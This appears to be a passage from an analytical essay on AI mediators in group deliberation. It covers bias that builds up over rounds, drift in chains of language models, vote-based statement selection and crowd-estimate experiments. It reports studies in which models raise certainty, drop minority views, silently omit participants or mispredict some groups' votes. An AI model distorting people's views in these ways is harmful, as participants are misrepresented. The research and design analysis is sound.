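The simulations also departed from the linear formula. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some individuals' opinions never settled unless anchoring was fairly high, although the average opinion did settle. In one variant, people used the AI less when their opinions were more extreme, and became less anchored when others disagreed with them more. The average ended further in the AI's direction when extreme users cut back on the AI more readily, and less far when anchoring loosened more easily. The linear formula implies the opposite in both cases, because less use of the AI should weaken its pull and looser anchoring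 should strengthen it.

### A central mediator that leans

In a deliberation, the leaning enters through the group statement instead of through each person's posts. The calculations in this part are new, and use the anchored participants from the section on neutral mediators, who hear only the mediator. The mediator takes its weighted average of current opinions and pulls the result towards ν:

m(t) = k(α₁x₁(t) + … + αₙxₙ(t)) + (1 − k)ν.

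The statement settles at

m* = (k(α₁λ₁x₁(0) + … + αₙλₙxₙ(0)) + (1 − k)ν) / (kλ̄ + 1 − k),

where λ̄ is the average anchoring, using the mediator weights. As before, participants count in proportion to α times λ. The leaning's share of the final statement is (1 − k)/(kλ̄ + 1 − k). With a fidelity of 0.9 and an anchoring of 0.3 for everyone, that is 0.1/0.37, or 27%. The leaning makes up 10% of the first statement, 16% of the second and 20% of the third. Its share of the participants' average final opinion is lower, at 19%, because they keep part of their starting opinions.

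| Fidelity (k) | Anchoring 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 27% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 59% | 81% | 98% | 100% |

If nobody is anchored, the final statement matches the mediator's leaning, and the participants' opinions affect only the path to it. Fidelity affects only how quickly the statement gets there. With a reliance of one half and a fidelity of 0.9, each round closes 5% of the remaining distance, so two rounds close about 10% of the initial distance, and closing half of it takes about 14 rounds.

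None of these figures depends on the size of the group, so recruiting more participants doesn't reduce the mediator's influence. A fully anchored person among 99 others with an anchoring of 0.3 has a 2.4% share of the final statement, which falls to 0.24% among 999 others, while the leaning's share is 27% in both cases. A fidelity of 0.9 has exactly the same effect as giving 10% of the mediator's weight to people who hold the opinion ν and never move, which means adding about 11 such people to a group of 100 or 111 to a group of 1,000.

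Measures of agreement will not reveal the leaning either. When everyone has the same anchoring, the final gap between two people is λ times their starting gap, whatever the mediator's fidelity or leaning. An organiser could test the mediator before the event by giving it many sets of opinions with known positions, then plotting the position of each statement it produces against the average position of the opinions in that set. The slope of a line fitted to these points estimates k, and the position where output equals input estimates ν.

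On a factual question, a mediator's leaning can be useful. Suppose that 100 participants have independent and equally accurate estimates, and that the mediator's leaning is a separate, unbiased estimate. A weight of 27% is then statistically right if the mediator's estimate is as informative as 37 participants' estimates combined. A language model may well reach that level on a technical subject that most participants have never studied. But the question of whether 16-year-olds should vote has no true value to estimate, so a 27% weight for the mediator is hard to justify.

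### Rewriting without new opinions

So far, the participants have supplied new opinions in every round. If the mediator instead keeps revising its own last draft, its leaning shifts the draft each time and no new input restores the original position. With a fidelity of 0.9, 59% of the original position remains after five rewrites, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty.

Cognitive scientists study a similar process called iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person's utterances and then produce utterances for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible language before hearing anything. The learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks a language at random according to the updated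 probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner picks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

The proof first shows that the prior is a fixed point. If the languages in a large set of such chains already occur with their prior probabilities, the utterances occur exactly as often as the learners' prior leads them to expect. Updating on those utterances and picking a language at random according to the updated probabilities therefore reproduces the same distribution. Standard results on Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, then show that the chain converges to the prior from any start, provided that learners can eventually move from any language to any other. Griffiths and Kalish explain the result intuitively by noting that the first speaker's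 data enter the chain once, whereas the prior affects every step.

One of their examples has two languages that agree on half of all objects, speakers who make errors 5% of the time, and a prior that favours the first language by 60 to 40. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, their formulas give the first language a probability of 36% after one learner, 50% after two and 56% after three. The probability approaches 60% as the chain continues.

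The result changes if learners always pick the most probable language instead of choosing at random. In the same example, the first language then has a long-run probability of 95% for any prior between 50% and 95% in its favour, so even a mild preference becomes near-certainty. The effect of a language model's prior therefore depends on which kind of learner the model resembles. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) sets out a method for telling the two apart.

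The rewriting formula is closely linked to Bayesian estimation. Suppose a reader has a bell-shaped prior centred on ν and sees a noisy report x of somebody's opinion. By Bayes' rule, the reader's best estimate is kx + (1 − k)ν, where k is lower when the report is vaguer. If a mediator works at all like this, its leaning will affect people who write two hesitant sentences more than those who argue their case at length.

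In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) report an experiment in which each person learned a numerical relationship from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged as the theory predicts. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same procedure to measure a language model's prior, running the model on its own answers until only the prior is left. But the theorem covers closed chains. If learners hear several people at once, or if what they hear also depends on facts about the world, those inputs affect the end point too. This applies to a deliberation in which people write something new every round, but not to a mediator revising its own draft.

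### Chains of language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six language models. At each step, a model received the previous text and the same instruction. They measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line to predict the final value of each property from its starting value. They define an attractor as the fixed point of that line, so the slope corresponds to the whole chain's fidelity and the fixed point to its leaning.

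Every combination of model, task and property had such a fixed point. The pull was weakest when the models rephrased a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity fell quickly to near zero, while rephrasing largely preserved the spread of positivity. The models also pulled in different directions, with GPT-3.5 making texts shorter, for example, and GPT-4o mini making them longer. These are old models, and none of the four properties is an opinion, but the experiment shows how easily a single test can miss a leaning. If a constant pull closed half the distance to its fixed point in 50 rewrites, each rewrite would have a fidelity of 0.986.

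Some distortions level off instead of building up in this way. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked whether models make claims sound more certain when they paraphrase them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase and then levelled off, even though many sentences had kept their original certainty. A constant pull towards one leaning would eventually have changed those too. The models apparently reach many different wordings that they then leave unchanged, so there are many fixed points instead of one, and the linear model exaggerates the long-run drift.

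In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), texts paraphrased 15 times settled into short repeating cycles, and switching between prompts or models barely disturbed them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that rephrased news articles moved away from the originals faster when several models took turns. In the linear model, alternating between two leanings leads to a point between them rather than back to what people wrote, which may explain why mixing models does not protect the content.

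In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through 100 steps of Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 details (34%) survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Names tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. In their other chains, texts with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence, and when a text contained several viewpoints, the weaker but valid considerations dropped out. People who read the final texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and found them less balanced.

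The models in these chains were told to share "the important parts", which encourages omissions, so a mediator told to represent everyone should lose less. A real deliberation also has a handful of steps rather than 100. The readers' ratings are more worrying, because participants asked to approve a statement may prefer the version that has lost more.

Direct evidence on political positions is still missing. *Stance Drift* (2026) measures how AI changes the stance of a message but leaves open whether the changes accumulate when a message passes through several models.

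### Knowledge collapse

A mediator's leaning moves the group's average opinion, but rewriting can also narrow the range of opinions without moving the average. If ν equals the group's average, the one-off bias is zero and the amplification formula predicts no shift. Each rewrite still multiplies everybody's distance from the average by the fidelity, k. In a group that averages 0.5, with a fidelity of 0.9, a person at 0.9 appears at 0.86 after one rewrite and at 0.64 after ten. A test for bias in the average would detect nothing, although that person's apparent distance from the average would have shrunk by about two thirds.

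*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this narrowing for a whole society. Language models tend to produce output near the centre of the distribution they learned from, which makes that part of knowledge easy to obtain. People in the model decide whether seeking out the full range is worth the effort. When they do, they also add to public knowledge, which is estimated from the 100 most recent contributions. Rare knowledge disappears from the estimate once too few people supply it, and the problem is worse when more of the truth lies far from the centre. People who expect to gain from unusual knowledge will still seek it out, which suggests a possible remedy.

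In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the same name refers to a different mechanism, in which good AI advice reduces people's effort to learn. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the main result of such a model depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, which nobody measured, and on the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. That assumption looks weak now that AI is proving major theorems. The objection does not apply to Peterson's argument in the same way, since an AI can produce new knowledge and still leave unusual views out of a summary.

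Deliberation has some protection against collapse because participants bring their own views in each round, but how much depends on where those views come from. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of models that retrieve their own earlier answers, points out that a person can write an article whose substance comes from a model's answer, and that AI-text detectors would not flag it. Participants who draft their contributions with an AI may bring a model's views into the deliberation in the same way. If everyone uses a writing assistant with the mediator's fidelity of 0.9 and the same leaning, each opinion is pulled toward that leaning twice and the combined fidelity is 0.81. With an anchoring of 0.3, the leaning's share of the final statement then rises from 27% to 44%, even though the mediator has not changed.

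## Mediators that choose statements by vote instead of averaging

An averaging mediator blends everyone's opinions, so a change in one person's opinion always moves the statement a little. The Habermas Machine instead selects a statement by vote. As Tessler and colleagues describe it, a language model drafts a pool of candidate statements, for example 32, from what the participants wrote. A second model uses each participant's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system converts these predictions into one ranking per participant, counts the rankings as ballots in a simulated election, and returns the winner or a shortlist. In the 2024 study, participants then voted by ranking the shortlisted statements themselves. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's high endorsement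 of the statements.

In an election, a change of opinion can change the winner only if it alters somebody's ranking, and even then it may not. The formulas for averaging therefore don't apply, so the end point and people's influence on it have to be worked out separately. The calculations below are new, except for results credited to a named work.

### Counting the ballots

The Habermas Machine can count its ballots with the Schulze method, which many organisations use for internal elections. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) works through an example with 30 voters and four options, which could be candidate statements.

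| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, D, B |
| 9 | B, A, C, D |
| 8 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, A, B, C |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |

The method first compares the statements in pairs. A beats B by 16 votes to 14 and C by 17 to 13. B beats C by 19 to 11, and C beats D by 20 to 10. D beats A by 18 to 12 and B by 21 to 9. Every statement loses at least once, and the majorities form a cycle in which C beats D, D beats A, and A beats C.

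To break the circle, the method also counts indirect wins. A path from one statement to another is a chain of wins, and it is only as strong as its weakest link. C lost to A directly, but C beats D with 20 votes and D beats A with 18, so there is a path from C to A with a strength of 18. The strongest path from A back to C is the direct win, with 17. C therefore ranks above A. The same comparison puts C above the other two:

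| C against | Strongest path from C | Strongest path back to C |
|---|---|---|
| A | via D, 18 | direct, 17 |
| B | via D, 20 | direct, 19 |
| D | direct, 20 | via B, 19 |

C wins the election despite losing two of its three direct contests. Schulze proves that comparisons of strongest paths never form a cycle, so there is always at least one winner. But when the majorities themselves form a cycle, the choice of rule can matter a great deal. An older rule picks the statement whose worst defeat is mildest. It agrees with the Schulze method almost 99% of the time in random simulations, but here it picks A, which the Schulze method ranks last.

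A statement that beats every other head to head is the only Schulze winner, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) notes. No chain of wins can lead from another statement back to it, because the chain would have to end with a win against it.

A language model that writes the candidate statements may produce twenty versions of one compromise and only one of another. Schulze proves that, under his method, near-copies that every voter ranks next to one another neither help nor harm the position they share. The older rule does not guarantee this.

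### Average, median and midpoint

Suppose five people hold the opinions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the pool has a candidate statement at every position, and everyone prefers the candidate closer to their own opinion. The majority-preferred statement is then at 0.2, the median.

A candidate at 0.2 beats any candidate above it by at least three votes to two, because the person at 0.2 and the two people below are all closer to 0.2. It also beats any candidate below it, since the person at 0.2 and the two people above then form the majority. The same argument works for any odd number of people.

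The table compares this result with the average and with a rule that protects the worst-off person by minimizing the greatest distance between the statement and anyone's opinion. That rule picks the midpoint between the two most extreme opinions. In the last column, the person at 1 has a reliance of 0.1 and the others have 0.5.

| Rule | First statement | If the person at 0.9 reports 1 | After many rounds, with one stubborn participant |
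|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smallest greatest distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

As before, exaggerating moves the statement toward a person's own view under averaging, but it achieves nothing under the median rule. The person at 0.9 can shift the median only by reporting something below 0.2, which would move the statement further away from them. The midpoint doesn't move in this example because the extreme opinions are already at the ends of the scale. On an open-ended question, such as how high a tax should be, the person with the highest figure could move the midpoint by half the amount they exaggerate.

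### The median person's view as the fixed point

The last column depends on what happens when people revise their opinions. Suppose the mediator returns the median, m, and people move towards it according to their reliance. Nobody moves past m, so it is also the median of the new opinions, and the mediator returns the same statement in the next round. Everybody with a reliance above zero converges to m. If people are anchored, each revised opinion lies somewhere between the person's starting opinion and m, so the statement still stays at m, but the participants never fully agree.

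Reliance therefore does not affect where the process ends. With an averaging mediator, the stubborn participant has 56% of the influence, as in the earlier group of five, and pulls the group from 0.44 to 0.69. The midpoint rule is even more vulnerable because only the two people at the ends count. The one at 1 is five times as hard to move as the one at 0, so the group ends at 5/6, or about 0.83.

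This protection doesn't make influence equal. If the person at 0.2 had started at 0.25, the result would have been 0.25, while an equally small change in anyone else's opinion would have made no difference. The others affect the result by determining who is in the middle. If the person at 0 had started at 0.5, the median would have been 0.5.

On a factual question, the median rule gives an informed minority no extra influence. If the people at 0.9 and 1 have read the relevant research, and their error variance is a tenth of the others', the informed benchmark is 0.84. The average is 0.40 away from it and the median is 0.64 away. An averaging mediator could give the two experts more weight, and their stubbornness would also bring the result closer to the benchmark. Under the median rule, they have to persuade at least one of the other three people to change sides.

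Even when everyone is equally well informed, the median discards some information. If five independent estimates have normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.20 and their median has a variance of about 0.29. But the median is less sensitive to large mistakes. If the person at 1 types 10 by accident, the average jumps to 2.24 while the median stays at 0.2.

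The median is one of the quantile rules, which return the opinion at a chosen place in the order, such as a quarter of the way up. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) derives these rules from robustness requirements, without assuming anything about how people's errors are distributed. The fixed-point argument works for all of them, because people who move towards a given opinion never cross it. The choice of quantile therefore determines whose view the group ends up with.

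### More than one dimension

With an even number of people, the median may not be a single point. If four people hold positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, no candidate between 0.1 and 0.2 loses to any other, and a tie-break has to settle the result.

When statements differ on two issues instead of one, there may be no statement that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose three people's positions form a triangle, with taxes along one axis and immigration along the other, and each person votes for whichever of two statements is closer to their position. Any statement lies off the line through at least one side of the triangle. Moving it straight onto that line brings it closer to the people at both ends of the side, and those two outvote the third. So every possible statement loses to some other statement.

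The Schulze method still returns a winner in such cases, but the winner depends on which candidates are in the pool. A new pool in the next round could produce a different winner even if nobody had changed their mind. Most political questions have several dimensions, so the stability of the median is best treated as a special case, and a mediator that holds elections may need a fixed stopping point.

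### Adding up agreement instead of counting rankings

An earlier system from the same research group chose among candidates by scores. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write 16 candidate statements for a group of up to five people. A second model predicted each person's agreement, and a welfare function combined the predictions into one score per candidate. Their functions form a single family:

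W = [(u₁^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / n]^(1/(1−γ)).

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, the score is the plain average, which utilitarians would favour. As γ approaches 1, it becomes the n-th root of the product of everyone's agreement. As γ grows without limit, it approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person, the standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose four people would rate statement X at 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement Y at 5.

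| Welfare function | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average (γ = 0) | 5.8 | 5 |
| Root of the product (γ = 1) | 4.7 | 5 |
| Least satisfied person (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 |

In theory, the choice of function can decide the result. But in an experiment with real groups, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three functions, either in the group's average agreement or in that of its least satisfied member. They suggest that the statements chosen for the highest average also tended to suit dissenters. Another possible reason is that a welfare function can only select from the drafts it is given, and 16 drafts from the same model rarely include both an X and a Y.

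The selection step was still useful. On questions that divided the group, at least one statement got unanimous agreement in 41% of cases with selection and 32% without. The statements also reflected the particular people in the group. When the model silently left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale than the included members did, but rated the writing about the same.

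Whether adding up agreement favours the average position depends on how people's agreement falls with their distance from a statement. In the group at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, total agreement is highest at the mean, 0.44, if agreement falls with the square of distance, and at the median, 0.2, if it falls in proportion to distance.

Adding up ratings takes account of how strongly people prefer one statement to another, which a vote ignores. Suppose three people rate statement A 5 and statement B 4, and two people rate A 4 and B 5. A wins by 23 points to 22, and by three votes to two. If one member of the minority now claims to rate A 1 and B 7, B wins on points by 24 to 20, but the vote is unchanged. Tessler and colleagues give this as a drawback of welfare functions, which require strength of preference to be comparable between people and may reward those who overstate theirs. Participants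 in these systems don't fill in the predicted scores, but they could write that a proposal is utterly unacceptable when they merely dislike it.

Rankings don't entirely remove the incentive to misreport preferences. If at least three statements can win, any deterministic ranking rule other than a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter for doing so. The median is an exception because it applies only when everyone's preferences fit on one line.

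### A slate instead of a single statement

When a group is split, any single statement will suit some people badly. A statement at 0.2 is far from the two people at 0.9 and 1. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes returning a slate of several statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

Their standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the process assigns each statement to about n/k people. The slate fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statements below it. In a group of 100 with five statements, for example, 20 people who share such a preference are enough for the slate to fail.

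The process builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement and the group of n/k people for which the lowest rating within the group is as high as possible. It then adds that statement to the slate, sets the group aside and repeats the search with the remaining people. For the five people above and a slate of two, it first gives the three people at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 a statement at 0.1, then gives the other two a statement at 0.95. Nobody is more than 0.1 from their statement, whereas the single statement at 0.2 left one person 0.8 away.

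To see why the process meets the standard, suppose there is a statement that all members of a group of n/k people would rate at least 5. When the process first sets aside a member of this group, the whole group is still available, so it could choose that statement for them. The statement it does choose has a lowest rating, among the people assigned to it, that is at least as high. That member therefore rates their assigned statement at least 5, so the process has not ignored the group.

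This guarantee assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly, always finds the best possible statement for a set of people, and can read about enough people at once. With 100 people and five statements, no process can guarantee the standard if the model can write for at most 16 people at a time. However, the proof of this impossibility relies on contrived preferences. If preferences have enough structure, random samples of participants are sufficient with high probability, and the sample size doesn't have to grow with the population.

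A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), shows how the guarantee weakens when the model is only approximately accurate. People may then fall short of the rating they could claim by up to twice the prediction error, plus the error in writing statements. If predictions can be wrong by one point on a seven-point scale, that alone allows a shortfall of two points.

Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy with GPT-4o. They used the views of 100 US residents to produce a slate of five statements, which they showed to 100 new people. They then matched each statement with 20 of these people, and 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. The figure was 78 for a simpler approach, in which the same model read all the responses and wrote five statements directly. The process had a larger advantage on the fairness standard. The largest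 group with a shared complaint that a statement from the other slate could answer had five members under the process and nine under the simpler approach, both well below the 20 needed for a violation.

### Power over the candidates

Whoever writes the candidate statements can determine the result of a fair vote. When opinions lie on a single dimension, a majority always prefers whichever of two candidates is closer to the median person, so the candidate closest to that person wins. Suppose that in the group with a median of 0.2, the mediator writes candidates only between 0.5 and 0.9. The statement at 0.5 wins. If people then move towards it and the mediator keeps writing candidates in the same range, 0.5 wins every round and the group ends up there.

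Adding candidates doesn't help if they cover the same range. Thirty-two candidates spread evenly from 0 to 1 would include one within 0.02 of any median, but thirty-two between 0.5 and 0.9 would still produce 0.5. A mediator's leaning does no harm, however, as long as the pool still reaches the median person's position. This makes an election safer than averaging, where even a weak leaning can build up over the rounds.

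According to Tessler and colleagues, the 2024 Habermas Machine had no mechanism for making its candidate statements diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. They argue that the pool should reflect the group's range of views in proportion. Fish and colleagues' system comes closer to this. Their model had difficulty identifying which participants might agree, so they sorted people into clusters and had the model write a statement for each cluster. On *Habermolt*, the participants' own agents write the candidates, so no central model controls the pool of candidates.

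### Power over the predicted votes

The median resists exaggeration, but it can still move a lot when the mediator misunderstands someone. If the mediator in the example misreads the person at 0 as holding 0.9, the average rises from 0.44 to 0.62, while the median jumps from 0.2 to 0.9. When a group is split almost evenly between two sides, misreading one person can switch the result to the other side.

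In a large group, prediction errors that affect everybody equally tend to cancel out. Suppose that 55 of 100 people prefer statement X and 45 prefer Y. If the mediator correctly predicts the votes of 80% of people on each side, it predicts 53 votes for X, and X still wins. But if it is correct for 80% of X's supporters and 95% of Y's, it predicts only about 46 votes for X, and the minority's statement wins. An accuracy of 80% is plausible, since the model in the abortion study correctly ordered 87% of pairs of ratings by the same person.

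An average accuracy figure would hide this kind of bias. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people from under-represented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who write in non-standard English or other languages. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that in these systems language models both write the statements and infer the preferences used to choose between them. If the models interpret a view poorly, they can therefore fail to write a candidate that expresses it well and also miscount its supporters.

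Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. A real vote on the shortlist also helps, but it can't bring back a statement that the simulated election eliminated. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements drew support from a group large enough to claim better representation. This check doesn't rely on the model's predictions, but it can reveal a missing position only if at least one participant has stated it.

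## Experiments in which people see each other's answers

In every model so far, people move towards what they read. Questions with known answers are the easiest way to test whether real people do this and whether it brings them closer to the truth. In the experiments below, which involve no AI, people answer a question, see what others answered, and answer again.

### Convergence without better answers

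Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12 people. The students answered six questions, such as the population density of Switzerland and the number of murders there in 2006, and answered each one five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing on two of the questions, the average of the group's latest answers on another two, and everyone's answers from all earlier rounds on the last two. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other. The condition with averages works almost exactly like a neutral mediator that weights everyone equally and uses only their latest answers.

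Both kinds of feedback made the answers much more alike, but the error of the group's collective estimate did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. At best, six of the 12 answers lie on each side of the true value. Feedback reduced the number on the side with fewer answers by about one, and the reduction was larger when students saw only the average. Yet the students' confidence in their answers rose more with feedback than without it. Anybody consulting such a group would therefore have less reason to trust its answers after feedback, even though its members agreed more closely and were more confident.

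Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so Lorenz and colleagues measured the collective estimate with the geometric mean, which very large numbers affect less. (The geometric mean of 10, 100 and 1,000 is 100, while the ordinary mean is 370.) On the population density question, the true answer was 184 people per square kilometre. The geometric mean of all the first answers was 132 and the ordinary mean was 2,644. But they showed students the ordinary mean, because it is familiar, and across the six questions it was closer to the truth than a student's own first answer only 21% of the time. The collective error still fell slightly in this condition, apparently by luck, because typical answers were too low and the inflated average pulled them upwards.

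The feedback probably made the individual students more accurate on average. The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people answer 60 and 120. Their mean is 90, with a squared error of 100, and the variance is 900, so their average squared error is 1,000. If both move halfway to the mean, they hold 75 and 105. The mean is still 90, but the variance falls to 225 and the average squared error to 325. So if diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have improved on average. Becker (2018) notes in a doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found this improvement, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain in the group's own estimate.

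### Groups of forty, with and without a centre

A larger experiment did find such a gain. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered once alone and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in a network. In 13 groups the network was decentralised, and everyone had four neighbours. In another 13 it was a star, with one randomly chosen person at the centre. That person saw the average of the other 39 answers, and the other 39 people saw only that person's answer. Nobody knew what kind of network they were in. Eight control groups answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

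The table shows the results for the decentralised and control groups, in standard deviations of the first answers to each question.

| Measure | Decentralised, first answer | Decentralised, third answer | Control, first answer | Control, third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

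The error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups. It hardly changed in the controls, so the improvement cannot be explained just by people reconsidering their answers. The error of the median also fell, from 0.76 to 0.67, but this is less impressive. On 21 of the 24 counting tasks, the mean was initially on the same side of the median as the truth, so any pull towards the mean would at first have improved the median. Averaging with equal influence would not have changed the mean, so its improvement needs a different explanation.

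In the star networks, answers converged about as much, but the group's estimate did not reliably improve, because the result depended on the person at the centre. When that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person could help even when they were less accurate than the group's mean. If the truth is 100 and the mean is 90, a central answer of 120 is further from the truth but still pulls the mean towards it. The central person's first answer pulled towards the truth in 30 of 57 tasks, about what chance would give.

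The DeGroot rule predicts a strong effect of this kind. Participants who kept their answer or moved towards what they saw without overshooting it moved an average of 37% of the way in the first revision and 26% in the second. At those rates, the central person's first answer would make up about 44% of the others' average final answer, compared with 2.5% if everyone's first answer counted equally.

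The person at the centre of the star network passed on a personal opinion, whereas a neutral mediator passes on everyone's average, which makes it closer to the decentralised design. The star network therefore doesn't show that every central mediator is dangerous. It is better evidence about a mediator that favours its own view, whose effect on accuracy depends on whether that view happens to lie on the same side of the group's view as the correct answer.

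A centralised network is not always worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. The Zurich data suggest this is because, when a few enormous guesses inflate the mean, a group will often do better by converging on one randomly chosen person's estimate than on its average.

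Across experiments, individuals gain more reliably than groups. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six experiments, including the two above, with 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. The diversity of answers fell in 90% of cases. In decentralised networks with numerical feedback, and in open discussion, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's mean got worse. In star networks whose mean got worse, individuals showed no systematic change. Organisers therefore need to decide whether individual or group accuracy matters to them. A deliberation can help participants who will later vote on their own even if it makes the group's estimate slightly worse, but for a joint forecast only the group's error matters.

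### Accurate people revised less

The group's mean improved in the decentralised networks because people with better answers moved less. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between a participant's initial error and how much they changed their answer. This is partly because accurate people also tend to start near the average and so have less distance to cover. Jayles and colleagues raised this as an objection to treating resistance to changing an answer as a sign of knowledge. When Becker and colleagues compared people who were equally far from their neighbours' average, the correlation fell to 0.25. It was stronger in the second revision (0.37) than in the first (0.13).

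This is better evidence than the Zurich data that holdouts know something. Madirolas and de Polavieja's earlier finding, that people who resisted influence gave better estimates, came from a reanalysis of the same 144 students, so it does not count as a separate experiment. But with a correlation of only 0.25, many people could be both stubborn and wrong. Stubbornness would give everyone the right influence only if people's reliance on others were strictly proportional to their error variance. The correlation is far from that, which fits the group's modest gain.

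Groups improved more when accurate members revised their answers less than inaccurate members did. Across 59 tasks, the correlation between the strength of this pattern and the improvement was 0.71. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because if the people furthest from the truth move the most towards everyone else, the mean has to shift towards those who were closer. The correlation shows how the mean improved, but it doesn't explain why accurate people revised their answers less.

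Participants seem to have had some sense of how good a particular answer was. The data offer little support for the alternative explanation, that some people are better at estimation and know it, because a person's error on one type of question barely predicted their error on another. The average correlation was 0.04 for counting questions and 0.03 for percentages. A mediator that weighted people by their records on earlier questions would have gained almost nothing from them here, although records may be more useful when all the questions come from one professional field.

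The same numbers weaken Pilgrim and Becker's finding that even the most accurate participants usually benefited from seeing others' answers. To avoid mistaking a lucky guess for skill, they classified people by their accuracy on other questions. But if accuracy hardly carries over between questions, many people in the top quarter were not experts on the question at hand. They also argue, on firmer theoretical grounds, that anyone with an independent estimate can always gain by giving the group some weight, though for a real expert that weight may be very small.

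Pilgrim and Becker also show that the change in a group's error depends on two competing tendencies. The group improves if influence goes to accurate people, provided the group does not overshoot the truth, and gets worse if influence goes mainly to people close to the average. They could not measure either tendency in the six experiments because influence in most of the experiments depended on stubbornness, which they could not estimate from the data.

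### Do people average, or do they discount what they have already heard?

A person who follows the DeGroot rule falls into persuasion bias, unlike someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. Experimenters can tell the two apart by letting people in a known network revise their answers several times and comparing those answers with what each rule predicts. *Networks: An Economic Perspective* (2016), a review of the economic literature, judges that the DeGroot rule, or naive averaging, fits better. It cites laboratory work by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people fell far short of rational updating even in very small networks, and field experiments by Grimm and Mengel, by Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, and by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri in which participants behaved more like averagers than like Bayesians.

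Fitting better than Bayes' rule is a low bar, and people followed an averaging rule only loosely in the revisions that Becker and colleagues recorded. In the first revision, 83.5% of answers fell between the person's previous answer and their neighbours' average, inclusive. In the second, 80.8% did. The rest broke the rule because they moved away from that average or past it.

Even the people who followed the rule gave others too little weight. If five people are equally accurate and one of them learns the average of the other four, the best response is to move 80% of the way towards it. Participants moved 37%. Their caution was partly reasonable, since they did not know how many people's answers went into the number on their screen. Still, in a single round of feedback, ignoring good information was probably a bigger problem than counting it twice.

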